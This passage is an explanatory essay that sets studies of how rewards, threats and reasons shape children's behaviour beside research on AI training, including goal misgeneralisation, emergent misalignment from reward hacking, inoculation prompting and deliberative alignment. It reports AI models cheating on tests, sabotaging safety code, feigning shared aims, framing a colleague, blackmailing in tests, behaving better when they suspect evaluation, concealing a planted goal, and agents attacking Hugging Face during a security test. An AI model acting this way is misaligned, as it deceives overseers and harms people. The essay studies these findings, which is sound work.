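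Most of these experiments gave rewards in a single session and measured interest soon afterwards. They show that a reward can change what people think an activity is for, but they don't show that a few rewards can change someone's lasting goals.

### Threats and reasons

Jonathan Freedman (1965) studied a situation much like that of the boy who leaves his sister's sweets alone while his mother is watching. He showed boys of about seven to nine some toys, including an attractive robot, and told them it was wrong to play with the robot. He warned some of them that he would be very angry if they did, and didn't threaten the others. Then he left the room, and nearly all the boys obeyed.

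Some weeks later, a different adult left the boys with the same toys and said they could play with any of them. Most of those who had heard the severe threat played with the robot, but only about a third of the others did.

Freedman's explanation was that a boy who obeys without much of a threat has to find his own reason, such as thinking that playing with the robot is wrong. Another part of the experiment supports this. When Freedman stayed in the room during the first session, so that the boys had no chance to disobey in secret, the two groups behaved alike later. But each group had only about twenty boys, and a boy who ignored the robot may just have found it boring.

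Ross Parke (1969) tested the effect of giving a reason. He sounded a buzzer when boys reached for certain toys, then left them alone with the toys. Boys who had also been told that the toys might break touched them less, and the timing of the buzzer affected their behavior less. The reason still applied when the boys were alone, because a fragile toy can break whether or not anyone is there to sound a buzzer.

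The evidence from ordinary homes is weaker. Martin Hoffman and Herbert Saltzstein (1967) found that twelve-year-olds whose mothers explained how misbehaviour hurt other people tended to feel more guilt and own up more often, while those whose mothers relied on force and threats tended to do so less. This pattern appeared mainly in middle-class families. The causation could also run the other way, since it is easier to reason with a child who listens. Grazyna Kochanska's (1997) findings suggest that the same discipline can affect children differently depending on their temperament. Gentle discipline predicted a stronger conscience in fearful toddlers but not in fearless ones, for whom a close relationship with their mother seemed to matter more.

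### What twin studies say about parenting

Parents who explain and parents who threaten may also pass on different genes, so the discipline need not be what makes their children differ. Twin studies try to separate the two. Researchers divide the differences between people in some trait into three shares: A for genes, C for whatever makes siblings in the same home alike, and E for everything else, including errors of measurement. Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of those that vary. The correlations between twins should therefore be

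r(identical) = A + C

r(fraternal) = A/2 + C

which gives C = 2 × r(fraternal) − r(identical).

Identical twins' scores on personality questionnaires typically correlate at about 0.5, and fraternal twins' at about 0.25. This implies that genes account for about half of the differences in personality, and growing up in the same home for almost none. Adoption studies support this, since unrelated children who grow up together are hardly more alike in personality than strangers.

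This is awkward for anyone who thinks parents shape character with praise and punishment, and it fits Byrnes's view that parents don't control the rewards that matter most. But it doesn't show that parents have no effect:

- C measures only *differences* between homes. If every parent taught their children not to steal, and every child learned it, the lesson would add nothing to C.
- A strict father might make one child obedient and another rebellious. His effect would then count towards E.
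- If combinations of genes matter, and not just each gene separately, the formula makes C too small.
- The samples contain few homes as bad as the Romanian institutions, where moving to a foster family made a large difference.

Personality also differs from goals. Knowing from a questionnaire whether someone likes parties gives little indication of what they would do with a stolen wallet. Upbringing clearly affects which religion people belong to and teenagers' political attitudes, although the effect on political attitudes fades once they leave home. Twin studies also find a modest effect on antisocial behaviour in childhood. All three are closer to goals than sociability is, but upbringing might shape them through instruction and example as easily as through reward.

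### The agent that ran past the coin

Developers can run cleaner tests than researchers who study twins, because they can train copies of the same program and change one thing. CoinRun is a simple video game in which a program gets a reward for reaching a coin. Lauro Langosco and his colleagues (2022) trained a program on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved the coin. The program had learned to go right, so it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level, skilfully dodging obstacles on the way.

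This is the standard example of goal misgeneralisation. In training, "go right" and "get the coin" had earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin in just 2% of the training levels, the program made the mistake much less often.

In another of their games, the agent got rewards for opening chests, and each chest needed a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agent kept collecting keys it had no use for.

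### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

A language model starts training with much more than the CoinRun program did, including ideas about what sort of person cheats. In 2025 Jan Betley and his colleagues used examples to train GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. They called this *emergent misalignment*.

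That model was trained to copy examples. In the November 2025 paper *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, Monte MacDiarmid and his colleagues at Anthropic tested whether rewards could have the same effect. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, either in extra training documents or in its instructions. They then rewarded it for passing tests on tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing tasks where cheating worked.

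Once the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' aims. In one test involving AI safety work, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

The researchers then repeated the training with a sentence telling the model that cheating was acceptable in this case, a method called *inoculation prompting*. The model still cheated, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%, according to *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026). The rule for giving rewards was the same in both versions, so the rewards alone can't explain the difference. Similarly, the children in Lepper's study got the same certificate whether or not they had expected it.

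### Attempts to repeat the result

Nobody outside Anthropic can rerun the original experiment, because the model and the tasks are private. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tried a version of it at the UK's AI Security Institute with four models that anyone can download. The models usually learned to cheat, but the effect on their other behaviour was inconsistent. One small model tried to frame a human colleague for wrongdoing in 71% of trials, but misbehaved in only 3% of trials in a scenario about a system for monitoring it. The largest model showed little or no increase in misbehaviour.

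Permission to cheat didn't clearly help either. On two of the tests, the models with permission misbehaved most. But Golechha and colleagues tried this on only one small model, with one run for each wording, and they later suspected that one of their training settings had weakened the whole effect. Other researchers have trained open models to cheat on a wider range of tasks, without first giving them documents about cheating, and seen almost no spread.

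Jose and Stastny had more success in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026). They trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so an honest solution would fail. Their misalignment score averages ten measures of misbehaviour on a scale from 0 to 1. Five models that learned to cheat without permission scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Models that had permission to cheat also did so, but scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

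They also tried giving the permission in advance. Before the rewards began, they trained a model on about 56,000 made-up documents that described cheating as a useful way for developers to find faults in their tests. This seemed to work at first, as the model's answers praised cheating, defended it in debates and approved of the model's own cheating. But after the model learned to cheat for rewards, it misbehaved more than models trained without these documents, with scores between 0.37 and 0.55.

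In another case, documents could change what the model learned. Jose and Stastny wrote roughly 19,000 documents saying that models that cheat tend to judge actions by their consequences. A model that read these and then learned to cheat justified its moral choices by their consequences much more often. Before this training, the model had not strongly associated cheating with this view of ethics. By contrast, much of what people write probably links cheating with wickedness, and the documents may have strengthened that link by mentioning cheating so often.

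The experiment used one model, and companies train on far more text about the behaviour they want. Still, the result is a reason not to judge a model's goals by the text it produces about them. Similarly, a parent can't assume that a child who can recite the reasons for a rule is motivated by them.

### Does permission change the meaning of the reward?

One explanation for why inoculation prompting works is that permission changes what cheating implies. A model that cheats without permission is acting like a dishonest programmer, so the reward also strengthens the other traits that go with being one. If the model has permission, it is just doing what it was asked. This fits an earlier result from Betley, who found no emergent misalignment in his tests when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for educational purposes.

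The other explanation, which doesn't depend on meaning, is that if an instruction already makes a model cheat, training has less to change in the model itself, and the behaviour goes away when the instruction does. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found some support for this when they trained models on examples of bad behaviour with instructions that asked for that behaviour. The instructions that worked best were mostly those that had produced the most bad behaviour before training, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of their five cases. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

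Riché and colleagues trained a small add-on that made a model misbehave, attached it while the model learned from flawed examples, and then removed it. The model learned less of the bad behaviour, even though no instruction had permitted it. These experiments used examples rather than rewards, so they don't settle why permission worked at Anthropic. Researchers could help separate the explanations by testing an instruction that makes a model cheat but describes cheating as wrong, provided that cheating normally spreads to other misbehaviour in that model.

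Permission may also hide some of the misbehaviour instead of preventing it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that models which passed the usual tests could still misbehave when a question resembled their training data. They trained GPT-4o on 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 22.3% of the same questions when told to answer in a format used in programming. Even training on 10,000 further examples of good behaviour didn't fully remove this effect in models trained on insecure code.

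Inoculated models had the same weakness. A sentence that looked like the original permission could set off the bad behaviour, even if it meant the opposite. This suggests that the models hadn't understood the permission as a person would. The effect was smaller, but didn't disappear, when models trained on their own answers or on written reasoning, both of which are closer to how companies train with rewards. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reports that including a few examples of good behaviour under different instructions partly fixes the problem.

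### Training on principles and reasons

Parke gave the boys a reason along with the buzzer, and AI companies have begun to do something similar. In 2022 Anthropic introduced a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of principles. A model then compares answers using the principles, and its judgments provide the rewards. In January 2026 the company published a much longer document, Claude's constitution, which it uses to train its Claude models. According to Jose and Stastny, the constitution includes inoculation prompting.

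OpenAI's version is *deliberative alignment*, which Melody Guan and her colleagues described in 2024. Developers first give a model the relevant rules, and it reasons about how they apply as it writes answers. They keep the best answers and train the model to produce them without seeing the rules. Finally, they reward it for answers that a second model, which can see the rules, judges to be good. The model learns from both principles and rewards, so we can't tell from its success which was responsible.

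In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, used this method to teach models not to hide their actions from users. Across their tests, the rate of covert behaviour in OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model also became more likely to mention that it might be in a test, and further experiments showed that this suspicion made it behave better. Some of the improvement may therefore depend on the model suspecting a test, as the boy's good behaviour depended on his mother being at home.

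In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Anthropic reported its impression that teaching a model the principles behind good behaviour can work better than training on demonstrations alone, and that doing both works best. According to a secondhand summary, Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, a model given an opportunity to blackmail someone in a test did so 22% of the time before the training, 15% after training on good responses, and 3% after training on good responses that included ethical reasoning. Examples in which the model advised people facing moral dilemmas worked as well as a much larger set of examples that resembled the test.

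The last result is the most informative about goals, because advising someone about a dilemma is very different from being tempted to blackmail someone. But the experiment compared two kinds of example, so it doesn't show that reasons work better than rewards. The Jerusalem Post reports that Claude models since Haiku 4.5 have not blackmailed anyone in these tests, and that Anthropic still regards the problem as unsolved.

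Other results are less encouraging. Tomek Korbak and his colleagues at OpenAI trained models on documents about well-behaved AI. Jose and Stastny report that the benefits often faded with further training and did not extend to more realistic tests.

### Agents that wanted to know how they were scored

Researchers have also had to infer agents' goals after something went wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a test of their security skills. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined the agents' behaviour and reasoning the following month in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* It concluded that their main aim seemed to be to understand how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

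The agents may have behaved this way because training taught them to care about their scores. But knowing how a test works is useful for many purposes, including doing the assigned task properly, so they might have wanted that knowledge only as a means to something else. The investigation also didn't compare them with similar agents trained without rewards, so it can't show that rewards caused the behaviour.

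### Why behaviour is a poor measure of goals

The clearest similarity between the human and model results is that learners who behave alike during training may behave differently later. Nearly all of Freedman's boys left the robot alone at first, and Jose and Stastny's models learned to cheat whether or not they had permission. Their later behavior depended partly on the threats or permission that came with the training. The comparison is limited because a boy who obeys a mild request probably thinks about why he is obeying, and nobody knows whether anything similar happens in a model.

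None of these experiments measured a goal directly. Lepper and his colleagues measured how many minutes children spent drawing, and Jose and Stastny scored conversations and made-up scenarios. A goal has to affect behavior across many situations, including ones that no researcher has tried.

People don't always pass that test either. In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave around 11,000 American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal in classrooms, at home and in games. The average correlation between two tests was only about 0.2, so a child who cheated in an exam might well return money that nobody would miss. Later researchers found more consistency when they combined many tests, but many of these children probably had no single rule about honesty. Similarly, a model that misbehaves only when a question looks like computer code may have no single goal for a test to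 find.

Learners can also recognise a test, which may change how they behave. A model that had learned to cheat misbehaved less when Golechha and colleagues told it that it was being evaluated than when they told it to behave well, though the differences were small and the researchers say they aren't confident in them. A child who notices an observer behind a mirror presents the same difficulty, but researchers can repeat a test on a model that has no memory of the first one, which they can't do with a child.

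With models, researchers can also examine the internal workings and test their methods on a goal they have planted. In 2025 Samuel Marks and his colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit known mistakes in the programs that score its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. They asked four teams, who didn't know about this goal, to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that could examine its parameters and training data found the goal, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.
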